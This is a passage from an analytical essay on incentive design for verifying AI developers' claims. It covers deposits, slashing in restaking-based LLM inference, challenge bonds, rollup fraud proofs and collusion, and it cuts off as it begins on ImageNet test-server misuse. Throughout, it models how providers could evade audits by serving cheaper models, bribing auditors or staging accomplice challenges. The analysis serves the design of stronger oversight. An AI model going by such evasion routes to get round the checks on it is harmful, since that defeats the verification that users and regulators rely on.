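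The foreseen failure at month 18.9 doesn't cause compliance to break down in earlier months, because Gan analyses each review date as a separate game with its own punishment. The model doesn't cover repeated renewals. If much of the benefit of complying today came from future renewals, a known end could weaken the agreement much earlier.

Other assumptions in the model also favour the agreement, including that findings are always true and public, and that the leader can't break out any faster as computing power grows. If it could, and 12 months of full-speed progress gave it a decisive advantage, the agreement would last only 12.4 months. The payoffs were chosen for illustration, not estimated. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in its own simulation a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced stage of AI first.

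The leader must also be willing to restart the race after a finding. In the main example it is willing, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But in the simulation that supplies the catch-up times, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses those risks in the game, the leader would rather fall behind than race, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the leader's threat to race believable after about six months, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

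## Collateral in place of patience

A developer that is about to leave the business loses little if the auditor refuses its future reports, but it can still lose money it has already handed over. Suppose it deposits collateral S with a third party before filing a report. If the auditor finds a lie, the developer forfeits the whole deposit at once, and the auditor refuses its reports from the next quarter on. A developer that leaves with a clean record gets the deposit back with interest.

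A lie still brings in g. With probability q it now costs the developer S on top of its future business, so honesty is at least as good when

g ≤ q(S + δv/(1 − δ)), or S ≥ g/q − δv/(1 − δ).

In the example g/q is still 12, and each unit of future business the developer would lose reduces the necessary deposit by one unit.

| Discount factor δ | Future business the developer would lose | Collateral needed |
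|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.923 | 12 | none |
| 0.95 | 19 | none |

A developer with roughly even odds of surviving the quarter needs to post almost as large a deposit as one that is certain not to survive it, or as an outsider who deals with the verifier only once.

The formula also applies to people inside the company. The manager who expected to stay for two years had a δ of 0.83, too low for refusal alone to deter her. Adding deferred pay worth about seven quarters of her share of the earnings would deter her, provided she forfeits it even if the finding comes after she has left.

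Collateral also keeps cooperation from unravelling by backward induction when the last round is known. With 12 on deposit, the developer is honest in the last quarter, so the auditor accepts that report, and the developer has future business to protect in the quarter before. With n quarters still to follow, that business is worth 19(1 − 0.95ⁿ), and the deposit only has to make up the difference between this and 12. The required deposit is 12 in the last quarter, 7.7 with five quarters still to follow, 4.4 with ten, 0.2 with nineteen and nothing with twenty.

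The required deposit rises by less than 1 each quarter, so the developer can fund each increase from what it earns by reporting honestly. But both sides have to expect those payments to continue. If the auditor thinks the last instalments won't arrive, it will refuse the last reports, and the developer will have less reason to be honest in earlier ones.

### Bonds in wages and profits

Becker and Stigler (1974) worked out this idea in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, which considered how to keep police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. A study note, *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), describes a two-period version in which the government chooses a wage for each period and can recover the cost through entrance fees.

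In the auditing example, a bribe is worth 3, and an officer who takes it has a one-in-four chance of being caught and losing the job and any extra pay. In the last period, the extra pay has to be 12 to deter the bribe. In the first period, the officer already stands to lose the next period's 12, which is worth 11.4 today, so extra pay of 0.6 is enough.

The two payments are worth 12 in total at the start. If the government charges new officers an entrance fee of 12, an honest officer breaks even. The officer has in effect posted a bond, earned interest on it and received it back at the end. Over a longer career, the government would pay the interest every year and return the bond as a pension.

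In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed how future profit can serve as the bond, even if a firm deposits nothing. In their model, a firm sells a product whose quality customers can't judge before buying. The firm could save money once by cutting quality, but its customers would then leave. To keep it honest, customers have to pay a price far enough above cost that the firm would lose more in future profits than it would save.

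In the auditing example, a developer with δ = 0.95 must earn at least 0.63 per quarter more than it could elsewhere. It earns 1. If competition pushed its profit below 0.63 while the temptation stayed at 3, refusal would no longer deter lies, even with the same audits. Developers that sell cheap services on thin margins may therefore need collateral more than highly profitable ones do.

High profits attract entrants, so Klein and Leffler also had to explain why competition doesn't eliminate those profits. They argued that firms spend the expected profits in advance on things that lose their value when customers leave, such as advertising for a brand name. A data centre is poor collateral because a developer that has lost everyone's trust can still sell it.

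### The deterrence ratio

The 12 in the auditing example is a special case of a more general quantity. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks whose members use their own equipment to supply services such as wireless coverage or computing, and an automated protocol pays them. Each provider posts collateral, usually called a stake. After each audit, the protocol records a pass or a fail. After a fail, the provider loses part of its stake, a penalty called slashing, and moves to a probation tier with lower pay.

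For each way of cheating, Qazi divides the gain by the rise in the chance of a failed audit. This deterrence ratio is 3/0.25 = 12 in the auditing example. If the auditor also wrongly fails 2 percent of honest reports, the ratio rises to 3/(0.25 − 0.02), or about 13.

The largest ratio, over every profitable way of cheating and every condition the provider might face, is Γ. Qazi proves that honest service is the best policy at every tier if and only if

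amount slashed + δ × (future earnings lost by failing instead of passing) ≥ Γ.

This must hold even at the tier where a provider has the least to lose. The theorem also assumes that honest providers want to stay and that a demoted provider can't gain by returning under a new name.

No stake can deter a way of cheating that doesn't raise the chance of a fail at all. Halving the share of reports audited doubles the ratio Γ. In the auditing example, Γ is 6 if the auditor examines every report, 12 if it examines half and 24 if it examines a quarter. Qazi expects the problem to be hardest in networks that sell AI computing, where auditors sample outputs and a good enough imitation may hardly raise the chance of a fail.

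One of Qazi's numerical examples shows how much stakes can save a network. Γ is 20, δ is 0.95, and honest work costs a provider 10 per period. The provider could earn 2 elsewhere. Audits wrongly fail honest providers 5 percent of the time. Locking up capital costs 10 percent of the stake per period, and the stake can't exceed 10. The cheapest design requires the maximum stake and pays 13.5 on probation and about 24 in good standing, for an average of 23.5. Without stakes, the pay gap between the tiers would have to double, and the average would rise to 32.

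A long probation can weaken the incentive to recover. If five probation tiers all pay the same low rate, a provider at the bottom gains nothing right away by passing an audit. With the same error rate and δ, the threat of failing again is only about two-thirds as strong as with a single tier. Qazi finds that one tier is the cheapest design unless something outside the model, such as a cap on probation pay, requires more tiers.

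Qazi is affiliated with Volt Capital, a venture-capital firm, and the paper contains no data from a working network. These are reasons for some caution about how easily real networks could meet the condition, but the theorem's algebra is short enough to check by hand.

### Forfeiting only part of the stake

Qazi assumes that a provider immediately restores its stake after every failed check. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies what happens if it doesn't. In the paper's model, a provider runs a large language model for paying users and backs its work with a stake that may also support other services, an arrangement called restaking. A dishonest provider runs a cheaper model and keeps the saving. The verifier repeats a small share of the work, and each time it catches the provider, the provider loses a fixed fraction of its remaining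 stake and then carries on.

Suppose, using figures from the paper, that the verifier checks 1 percent of rounds and takes 20 percent of the stake when it finds cheating. Cheating saves a quarter of the reward for a round. A stake of 125 times that reward passes the usual one-round test, because the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.20 × 125 = 0.25 of the reward, the same amount that cheating saves.

After one finding, the stake is 100 and the expected penalty is 0.20, but cheating still saves 0.25. After a second finding, the expected penalty is 0.16. A provider that always cheats therefore breaks even on average until the first finding and makes a growing profit afterwards.

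Patience makes lying more attractive here, the opposite of its effect under permanent refusal. A finding against the provider takes away none of its future business and makes later cheating cheaper, and a patient provider gives those later rounds more weight.

| Discount factor δ | Gain from always cheating with a stake of 125, relative to honest earnings | Stake that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
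| 0.92 | 0.6% | 128 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 130 |
| 0.98 | 2.2% | 137 |
| 0.99 | 4.1% | 150 |
| 0.995 | 7.1% | 175 |

As δ approaches 1, the stake needed grows without limit. A provider can never lose more than its stake, so the stake has to exceed everything the provider could save by cheating for as long as it stays. Expelling providers whose stake has become too small comes too late to help much. If each finding removes 20 percent of the remaining stake, reducing the stake to less than a tenth of its original size takes eleven findings, or about 1,100 rounds of constant cheating.

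A stake of 25 passes the one-round test if a provider caught cheating loses all of it and is expelled. At δ = 0.95, a provider that cheats until the verifier catches it can then expect 16.8 rewards in total, compared with 20 for an honest one. A stake of 25 is more than necessary, because an expelled provider also loses future business worth 19. By the collateral formula, a stake of 6 is enough, compared with 130 under partial forfeiture.

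The rule matters just as much in the auditing example, here with δ = 0.95.

| After a finding | Collateral needed |
|---|---|
| The auditor refuses the developer permanently | none |
| The developer forfeits everything, posts a new deposit and carries on | 12 |
| The developer forfeits a fifth, tops up the deposit and carries on | 60 |
| The developer forfeits a fifth and carries on without topping up | 117 |

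Designers still prefer partial forfeiture because audits of language models are sometimes wrong. The same model can give slightly different results on different hardware, and under full forfeiture one such mismatch could cost an honest provider its whole stake.

### How much could providers really gain?

The theorem about partial forfeiture holds for any figures, but the size of the gain from cheating depends on them. Shang and colleagues report that three existing services pass the one-round test but still allow profitable cheating. At δ = 0.95, they put the gain at 5.4 to 8.2 percent of honest earnings for EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9 percent for VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5 percent for Sertn.

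These estimates don't fit well with the rest of the paper. The table of gains uses the paper's inputs for a service like EigenAI, and at δ = 0.95 the gain is only 0.9 percent. The paper also puts providers' actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 rewards, when 130 would be enough. With stakes that large, constant cheating would lose money. On these figures, only a service whose stake barely passes the one-round test has the problem.

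The estimate of δ is also doubtful. Shang and colleagues treat a round as one day and calculate δ by multiplying the chance that a provider stays another day by a discount for the return it gives up on locked capital. From 90 days of departures from EigenLayer, a large restaking platform, they estimate that 0.5 to 1.5 percent of providers leave each day. Locked capital costs another 0.013 to 0.020 percent a day. These rates imply a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, but the paper uses 0.92 to 0.98. Correcting this makes partial forfeiture look worse, though even at 0.995 a stake of 175 rewards is enough.

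What counts as a round is a larger uncertainty. The paper defines the reward per query but δ per day. If a round is one query, a provider that expects to answer 10,000 queries needs a stake of about 2,600 times the reward per query, and one that expects to answer a million needs about 250,000 times. Some existing services would fail after all.

Shang and colleagues propose keeping partial forfeiture but making it depend on the provider's record. The verifier would audit suspicious providers more often and take a larger share of their stakes. For some time after asking to withdraw, a provider could still lose its stake. They prove that this deters sufficiently patient providers from cheating at any constant rate above a chosen minimum. Whether it deters all more complicated cheating plans is an open question.

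They also simulated the proposal against two fixed-rule systems, at δ = 0.95. All three checked at least 20 percent of rounds, far more than existing services do. The fixed-rule systems took 50 and 40 percent of the stake after a finding, while the new one deliberately started with a base penalty of 10 percent.

| Strategy | Fixed rules, 50% penalty | Fixed rules, 40% penalty | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
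| Cheat at the most profitable constant rate | +9.4% | +13.6% | +6.2% |
| Cheat, then leave | +11.8% | +13.5% | +9.3% |

The paper's headline result is that the new system reduces the profit from cheating by 31 to 54 percent compared with the weaker fixed system. Compared with the stronger one, the reduction is 21 to 34 percent, and cheating is still profitable. When the researchers raised the basic penalty to 20 percent, constant cheating still gained 2.9 percent. At 30 percent, neither cheating strategy was profitable. In another run, full forfeiture left strategic cheaters more than 80 percent worse off than honest providers.

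### Adding reputation to a stake

A simulation gives some idea of how much reputation adds to a stake. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, propose a system for dividing the income from AI-generated images among the people who supplied the data, models and prompts. Independent operators do the computing and could save money by cutting corners. In the simulation, 100 operators learned by trial and error over 500 rounds whether honesty was profitable.

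| Arrangement | Honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits or penalties | 1.2% |
| Stake, with audits of 10% of tasks | 89.1% |
| The same, with reputation affecting future income | 95.7% |
| Stake, with audits of every task | 98.8% |

Shi and colleagues calculate that adding reputation had the same effect as raising the audit rate from 10 to about 14 percent. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the operators were still exploring at the end by choosing at random about 2.4 percent of the time. If half of those random choices were dishonest, that would explain why 1.2 percent of all choices were still dishonest under full auditing. Excluding those dishonest random choices, reputation cut the dishonest share from about 9.7 to 3.1 percent.

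The paper's stake formula allows the same substitution as the auditing example. When an operator forfeits its full stake, each unit of future income it would also lose reduces the stake needed by one unit. But Shi and colleagues have not tested the system with real operators, and a company that plans its cheating carefully might find opportunities that agents learning by trial and error would miss.

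### False alarms and locked-up money

A deposit has to be larger when the auditor makes mistakes. With e = 0.02 and only one report to file, an honest developer expects 1 − 0.02S and a lying one expects 4 − 0.25S, so S must be at least 3/0.23, or about 13. The honest developer then loses an average of 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 per period, about a quarter of its earnings.

Replacing the deposit with some other penalty wouldn't reduce this loss. Any penalty just large enough to deter lying must reduce the developer's payoff by about 13, and an honest developer incurs it 2 percent of the time. But somebody receives a forfeited deposit, just as somebody would receive the damages a developer could pay to clear its record.

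In principle, a large enough deposit can deter lying whenever e is below q. But if e is above 1/16, an honest developer loses more in wrongful forfeits than it earns and won't take part. Permanent refusal has the same limit, however patient the developer is. Collateral is more useful when the threat of refusal is only slightly too weak. At e = 0.03, that threat fell to 2.66, just short of the temptation of 3. A deposit of 2.4, which the developer forfeits along with its good standing, makes up the difference.

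Locking up money also has a cost. Suppose the developer could earn 1 percent more per quarter by using the money elsewhere. A deposit of 13 then costs it another 0.13 per quarter. At that rate, an honest developer would agree to any deposit up to 1/(0.02 + 0.01), or about 33, so the verifier can choose an amount between 13 and 33. If locked capital costs 5.7 percent or more per quarter, no deposit can both deter lying and keep an honest developer in the market.

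Developers with expensive funding would reach that point first. A developer that may not survive the year needs the largest deposit and probably has the most trouble borrowing it. But a refundable deposit can leave an honest newcomer much better off than unpaid probation. If new names are free, checks are error-free and capital costs 1 percent per quarter, a newcomer's business is worth 17.6 with a deposit of 12, compared with 7.2 under 20 quarters of unpaid probation.

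A guarantor could put up the deposit for a fee. It would need a way to recover the money from the developer or its owners after a finding, because otherwise they would have nothing to lose by lying.

The deposit must also stay in place until the evidence arrives. If that takes eight quarters, a developer with no future business to protect could file eight false reports before it loses its one deposit. Ignoring discounting, it would gain 24 and face a 90 percent chance of at least one finding against it, so the deposit would have to be about 27 instead of 12. Pledging one stake to several services creates a similar problem, because the provider can cheat all of them and lose the stake only once.

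### Harms larger than any deposit

The deposit needed to deter a lie depends on what the developer gains, not on the harm the lie causes. A deposit of 12 deters a lie worth 3 to the developer even if the lie could cost the public thousands, although the deposit would do little to compensate the victims.

Collateral also does little to make developers careful when they aren't lying. Suppose that omitting a precaution creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing 100,000, for an expected harm of 100. A developer with a deposit of 12 and future business worth 19 can lose at most 31, so it expects to lose only about 0.03 by taking the risk. It would therefore skip any precaution that costs more than that.

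Lawyers call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that this problem could be extreme for AI and proposes making the government the insurer. Developers would pay a fee for every training run above a certain size, with higher fees for riskier runs. They would pay for the risk in advance, while they still have money. Trout contrasts this with the fees the US government charged nuclear operators. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely didn't reduce them.

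To estimate the risks, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers themselves. It would pay the most for answers that prove more common than respondents had predicted, which can reward honesty if most others are honest. It could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. But a developer might still lower its fee by hiding a failed test from everyone else, so the scheme gives developers a new reason to lie. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

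Deposits are an impractical way to deter lies when the gain from lying is very large. If a secret breakthrough were worth 100 to a developer with δ = 0.95, and the auditor had a one-in-four chance of finding out in time, the deposit would have to be 400 − 19 = 381, about twenty times the 19 that the developer's good standing is worth.

### Who holds the money

If the auditor keeps forfeited deposits, a finding brings it 13 whether or not the developer lied. If the deposits go to the treasury, the auditor gains nothing by reporting a lie, and a developer it has caught would pay almost 13 to keep it quiet, or more if the developer also has future business to protect. A larger deposit makes that bribe larger. Becker and Stigler set out to solve this problem, and the auditor may need to post a bond of its own.

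They also proposed letting private enforcers keep the fines they win and making those who lose pay the accused party's legal costs. Suppose the auditor receives half of a forfeited deposit of 13, and an invented finding is upheld on independent appeal one time in five. Inventing a finding then earns the auditor 1.3 on average. Charging the auditor about 1.6 for each finding not upheld on appeal would remove that profit, but it would also make the auditor more reluctant to report a lie it can't fully prove.

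A protocol can hold the deposit and slash it automatically, so there is no official to bribe at that stage. But someone still has to supply the evidence, and a developer could bribe that person.

Cash or government bonds make better collateral than a developer's own shares because they keep their value even if the developer is about to fail. The shares get their value from the future business that the developer would lose anyway, so when that business is worth little, the threat of losing the shares is weak too.

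## One-off challengers and the bonds they post

Refusal and forfeited deposits work only if somebody notices the lie. The auditor in the example misses three lies in four, but other people may notice some of these. A former engineer may remember that a test never ran, or a customer may see a model do something its report rules out. If outsiders exposed one in ten of the lies the auditor misses, q would rise from 0.25 to 0.325, and the deposit needed from a developer with no future business would fall from 12 to 9.2.

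Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a system in which anyone can challenge work done by AI agents. They argue that fixed benchmarks miss rare failures and encourage developers to optimise for the leaderboard. Under their system, a developer could post money behind a claim that its model refuses prohibited requests, and anyone who caught the model failing in real use could collect some of that money.

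The threat of future refusal has no effect on a challenger who appears only once. A rival could challenge a true report just to delay a launch, lose the case and never come back. A less visible problem is that someone who suspects a real lie may say nothing, because proving it would cost more than they could expect to win. Making challengers post a bond discourages false challenges, but it also makes true ones less attractive.

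False challenges can cancel out the benefit of letting outsiders challenge reports. In the example, one percentage point of false alarms offsets four points of detection. If outsiders raise detection by 7.5 points but their false challenges lead to wrongful findings against another 1.9 percent of honest reports, deterrence is no stronger than before.

### A challenge step by step

A challenge to a developer's report could go as follows:

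1. **Claim.** The developer files its report, with a deposit behind it.
2. **Window.** Anyone may dispute the report for a fixed period. If nobody does, it stands.
3. **Bond.** A challenger submits evidence and posts a bond B.
4. **Ruling.** An independent panel decides whether the report is false. In Operator, anyone can challenge the ruling too, and a new panel then reviews it. This continues until a ruling goes unchallenged. Panel members post bonds of their own, which they can lose by ruling wrongly.
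5. **Payment.** If the report is false, the developer forfeits its deposit, and the challenger gets the bond back along with a reward R. If the report is true, the challenger forfeits the bond.

Investigating and arguing the case costs the challenger F, whatever the outcome. If p is the chance that the claim is false and the panel always rules correctly, challenging is worthwhile when

pR − (1 − p)B − F ≥ 0, or B ≤ (pR − F)/(1 − p).

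Suppose the developer has deposited 12, a successful challenger receives 10 of it, and F = 1. An honest challenger who thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false will accept a bond of up to (5 − 1)/0.5 = 8.

A spoiler might have no particular reason to doubt the report and put the chance that it is false at 2 percent. Delaying the developer is worth 3 to this spoiler even if the challenge fails. The spoiler's expected payoff is 0.02 × 10 + 3 − 1 − 0.98B, or 2.2 − 0.98B, so a bond above about 2.2 deters the challenge. Any bond between about 2.2 and 8 therefore deters this spoiler but not the honest challenger.

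Honest challengers with weaker evidence will accept only smaller bonds.

| Challenger's estimate that the claim is false | Largest bond worth posting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 70% | 20 |
| 90% | 80 |

With no bond, an honest challenger gains by challenging if it estimates at least a 10 percent chance of being right. A bond of 2.25 raises that threshold to 27 percent, and a bond of 8 raises it to 50 percent. So if the verifier can estimate what spoilers gain, it should keep the bond close to the minimum that deters them. If delay is worth more than about 8.6 to a spoiler, a bond large enough to deter it will also deter an honest challenger with an even chance of being right. A rival laboratory racing to launch first could easily gain that much from delay.

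A very small bond causes another problem, because it can let people profit from challenging without investigating. Suppose F is entirely the cost of an investigation that would settle whether a claim is false. A challenger who thinks one claim in ten is false, and faces a bond of 0.5, earns 0.55 on average by challenging blindly. Investigating first and challenging only false claims earns nothing on average. At a bond of 2.25, blind challenges lose money on average. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) finds the same effect in a model of blockchain validators, who would rather challenge at random than pay for a search if they have very little at stake.

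### Pricing the delay

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain, has had to set such bonds. About once an hour, someone posts a claim to Ethereum about the state of the network's accounts, and others have roughly seven days to dispute it by posting a rival claim. A dispute can add seven days, during which no user can complete a withdrawal to Ethereum.

Arbitrum's designers based the bond on the harm from this delay. In October 2024 users had about $3.4 billion in the system. If they all wanted to withdraw at once and could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, an extra week's wait would cost them $3.27 million. The designers recommended a bond above $3.7 million and proposed 3,600 ETH, then worth about $9.2 million.

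An auditor could use the same method, since a developer's loss from a month's delay is much easier to estimate than an unknown rival's gain. But the gain may be larger than the loss, for example if the rival wins a customer for years by launching first.

Arbitrum also limits the delay a spoiler can cause. Its dispute system, BoLD, handles all challenges to a claim in parallel, so further false challenges don't lengthen the delay. An auditor could similarly hear all challenges to a report together. The auditor could also let the developer release its system during the dispute. This would remove most of the spoiler's gain, but a lying developer would keep profiting until the ruling.

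Another defence is to raise the bond with each new challenge. *Fraud Proof Protocols* describes a version in which the first claim requires a basic bond, the second twice as much, the third three times as much, and so on. With a basic bond of 2.25, ten false challenges to one report would require bonds totalling 124 instead of 22.5. But an honest challenger who came eleventh would have to post 24.8, so the verifier would need some way to let people join an existing challenge instead of starting their own.

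### The Operator condition

Shi and Joo state a single condition for the whole Operator system:

B > F/P.

Here B is the bond of whoever made the claim, F is the cost of challenging the claim, and P is the estimated probability that the claim contains an error. If the challenger receives the whole bond and posts none, their expected payoff is PB − F, and the condition follows from this. Shi and Joo conclude that when the condition holds, cheating is irrational and correct work is a Nash equilibrium.

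The condition makes challenges profitable but leaves out what the claimant gains by cheating. If F = 1 and P = 0.5, a bond of 2.5 satisfies it. The developer in the example gains 3 from a lie, so this bond wouldn't deter it even if somebody exposed every lie. If outsiders and auditors together expose one lie in four, the bond has to be 12 to deter lying.

Li, in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, separates the requirement that the penalty exceed the attacker's gain from the requirement that the challenger's reward exceed the cost of monitoring. Shi and Joo blur the two, partly because they use P both for the chance that an error exists and for the chance that somebody challenges an error. The chance of a challenge can be close to zero even when an error is likely, as with a lie that only two employees know about.

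The bond required of the claimant grows without limit as errors become rarer. Shi and Joo allow for a challenger's bond, which makes challenging less attractive and so increases the claimant's required bond further.

| Chance that a claim is false | Claimant's bond needed, no challenger's bond | With a challenger's bond of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 1% | 100 | 323 |
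| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,248 |

If every claimant were honest, P would be 0 and no bond would be large enough to make checking worthwhile. This is the verifier's dilemma again, with outsiders in the auditor's place. So if checking costs anything and challengers care only about money, universal honesty can't be the equilibrium that Shi and Joo describe.

Shi and Joo of Operator Labs expect better language models to strengthen the system by making errors easier to detect and cheaper to expose. Cheaper challenges would help, since halving F halves the bond in the middle column. But if better models also make fewer errors, P falls and the required bond rises again. Operator is meant only for tasks where someone can demonstrate an error at a reasonable cost, which excludes many claims about how a company trained its model.

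### How much cheating remains

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) calculates what happens when a submitter and a validator respond to each other. The submitter runs a machine-learning model and posts the result on a blockchain. The validator can rerun the model and dispute the result. If it does, the two repeatedly halve the stretch of computation they disagree about until a single step is left, which the blockchain runs itself. A dispute over a billion-step computation takes about 30 rounds.

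Let F be the cost of running the model, L the validator's loss if a false result goes undetected, G the submitter's gain from such a result and S its deposit. In equilibrium the submitter cheats with probability F/(R + L), and the validator checks with probability (G + F)/(G + S). (The theorem as printed gives a different checking rate, but its proof supports this one.)

Suppose the deposit is 12, the reward is 10, the gain is 3, the cost is 1, and the validator loses nothing from undetected lies. The submitter then cheats 10 percent of the time and the validator checks 27 percent of results, so about 7 percent of all results are false and go undetected.

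Raising the deposit to 120 and the reward to 100 cuts cheating to 1 percent, but the validator then checks only about 3 percent of results, so each remaining false result is much more likely to go undetected. The larger deposit still makes the system safer, because the share of all results that are false and undetected also falls to about 1 percent.

Adding more challengers doesn't solve this problem. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) models validators who share the reward equally when they find a false claim. As their number grows, each checks less often, and the chance that at least one checks stays the same. With the paper's figures for a system holding $1 billion, going from one validator to twelve raises the rate of false claims from about 0.9 to 3.4 per million.

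These models assume that everyone checks only for money. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better because some people are altruistic or care about their reputation. People can also learn about a lie without looking for one. A departing engineer who already has the evidence needs to spend almost nothing on investigating, and a developer can't weaken that person's incentive to challenge by lying less often. Insiders like this are probably a better reason to allow outside challenges than strangers looking for a reward.

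Conway and colleagues' own remedy is to fine validators that don't check results. For a random fraction of results, a validator must send a response that it can work out only by running the model. If the fine multiplied by the chance of having to respond exceeds the cost of running the model, the validator's best policy is to check every result, and the submitter then never cheats. *Looking for Attention* (2025) analyses tests spread over many validators. Each validator's chance of facing a test is inversely proportional to the number of validators, so fines would need to be ten times as large with ten validators as with one.

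This works for registered validators, who have deposits to lose, but a regulator can't fine a member of the public for failing to investigate a developer.

### When several people find the same lie

A developer that expects its false report to be exposed can also have an accomplice challenge it first. The developer loses its deposit of 12, but the accomplice collects the reward of 10, so together they lose only 2. The deposit would have to be 22 for them to lose at least 12 in every case.

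Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any reward rule can handle such collusion. They set two objectives for cases where a proposer makes a false claim. Every honest challenger should at least break even on average, even in the worst case, and the proposer and its accomplices should together lose at least a chosen fraction η of the deposit.

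The model has N potential challengers, fewer than half of whom may collude with the proposer. A challenge costs no more than a known amount, and an honest challenge always exposes the proposer's lie. The protocol pays part of the forfeited deposit to the winning challengers and destroys the rest. The colluding challengers also file valid challenges, to recover as much of the deposit as they can.

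If only one challenger can win, the result depends on who decides the order of challenges:

- **The proposer sells places in the queue.** An accomplice can outbid everyone, because its payment goes back to the proposer. Honest challengers never win and lose whatever they spent on investigating.
- **An outside operator sells the places.** Honest challengers can win, but competition pushes the price up until almost nothing is left to cover the investigation.
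- **A lottery decides.** Each challenger wins one time in N, so the reward must cover N investigations plus the cost of pursuing one case. With enough challengers, any fixed deposit is too small.

The proposed solution destroys part of the deposit and splits the rest equally among all valid challengers, so being first brings no advantage. Suppose four of ten challengers are accomplices, each challenge costs 1, and the coalition must lose at least 70 percent of the deposit. A deposit of 13.3 is just enough. The protocol pays out 10 and destroys 3.3. Each honest challenger breaks even, and the coalition gets back 4, so it loses 9.3.

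Lee and colleagues call this solution scale-free because the deposit depends on the number of accomplices instead of the total number of challengers. They acknowledge that this holds only while accomplices exceed a fraction 1 − η of the total. With four accomplices among twenty challengers, the deposit must be 20, because it has to repay everyone's costs.

By the paper's formulas, a fair lottery needs a smaller reward than letting every challenger win. If half of each challenger's cost is for investigating and half for pursuing the case, ten challengers require a reward of 5.5 times one challenger's cost under a lottery and 10 times when everyone wins, because all ten then have to pursue the case. The advantage of having many winners is that it works even when someone can manipulate the order of challenges. This matters because a lying developer knows about the lie before anyone else and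 can have an accomplice's challenge ready when the window opens.

The results cover only missing challenges. In the model, each challenger posts a stake, but the stake never enters the payoffs, so the paper doesn't show how to deter false challenges. The first objective is also very demanding, because the public needs only one person to expose a lie, and it may not matter if nine others lose money investigating it. Lee and colleagues reply that a weaker objective would make safety depend on who happens to take part.

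Arbitrum deals with accomplices by keeping the reward very small. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, people who post challenge bonds on the correct side get them back and share 1 percent of the confiscated funds. The FAQ also proposes paying interest to those who post the main bonds. Such a small reward can work because Arbitrum's users would lose their own money if a false claim succeeded. An outsider challenging an AI developer usually has no such stake. With a deposit of 12, a reward of 1 percent would be 0.12, far below the cost of 1.

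### Honest challengers without money

The bond calculation assumes that challengers can afford any bond worth posting. A former employee who is 95 percent sure that a report is false would find it worthwhile to post a bond of up to 170, but may not have even 3.

Arbitrum concedes that its bonds may limit small participants unless they pool their money, and it provides a contract through which strangers can fund a bond together. They have about 6.4 days to do so after seeing a false claim. They don't need to trust each other, because each can run the network's software and check which claim is right.

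Nehab, de Paula and Teixeira (2024), who present a competing system called *Dave*, object that expensive bonds still exclude independent challengers. They also estimate that an attacker with about 6.5 times the honest side's money could exhaust that side's funds and win. In Dave, bonds are cheap and anyone can help defend the correct claim. The defenders' costs grow only logarithmically with the attacker's spending, and the defenders get their money back afterwards. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) uses rewards from early disputes to fund the bonds for later ones, so an honest party doesn't need more of its own money as the number of disputes grows.

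All these systems are used to check computations that have one correct result, but someone asked to back a former employee's challenge usually can't rerun anything and has to judge whether the employee is telling the truth. A backer who thinks the odds are even and puts up a bond of 3 needs at least 3 of the 10 reward to break even. That leaves the employee up to 7, so such deals seem feasible when the evidence is reasonably good.

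Shi and Joo also suggest subsidizing some challengers to investigate even when they don't expect a profit, especially where errors attract little attention. If a regulator paid everyone's cost of 1, the honest challenger with even odds would accept a bond of up to 10. But the spoiler would collect the subsidy too, so deterring it would take a bond of about 3.3 instead of 2.2. Paying only a few selected investigators avoids this problem. They would also return regularly, so the regulator could stop funding any who filed frivolous challenges.

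The verifier could also refund the bond if a challenge was reasonable but failed. Suppose the panel refunds 80 percent of honest challengers who turn out to be wrong, and mistakenly refunds 10 percent of spoilers. Then an honest challenger who puts the chance of a lie at 30 percent would accept a bond of up to 14.3 instead of 2.9, while a bond of 2.5 would still deter the spoiler.

Refunds therefore help people with incomplete evidence a great deal, as long as the panel can recognise a reasonable mistake. But spoilers would learn to make their challenges look plausible. If they got refunds as often as honest challengers, deterring them would take a bond of 11.2. The challenger at 30 percent would still accept this, but one at 20 percent would accept at most 6.3.

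## What verifiers have done after catching a developer

Real verifiers that learned of a breach have mostly responded mildly. In 2015 the organisers of an image-recognition contest asked a company to stay away for a year. In 2025 a chatbot leaderboard changed its rules. In 2026 the Australian government announced plans for new laws. None of them permanently excluded a developer, but only the first case looks much like a defection.

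### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its annual contest was once the best-known measure of progress in image recognition. Between contests, teams could test their programs on hidden images by submitting results to a server, at most twice a week. Without a limit, a team could try many slightly different programs and report whichever happened to score best, or start designing its programs around the test.

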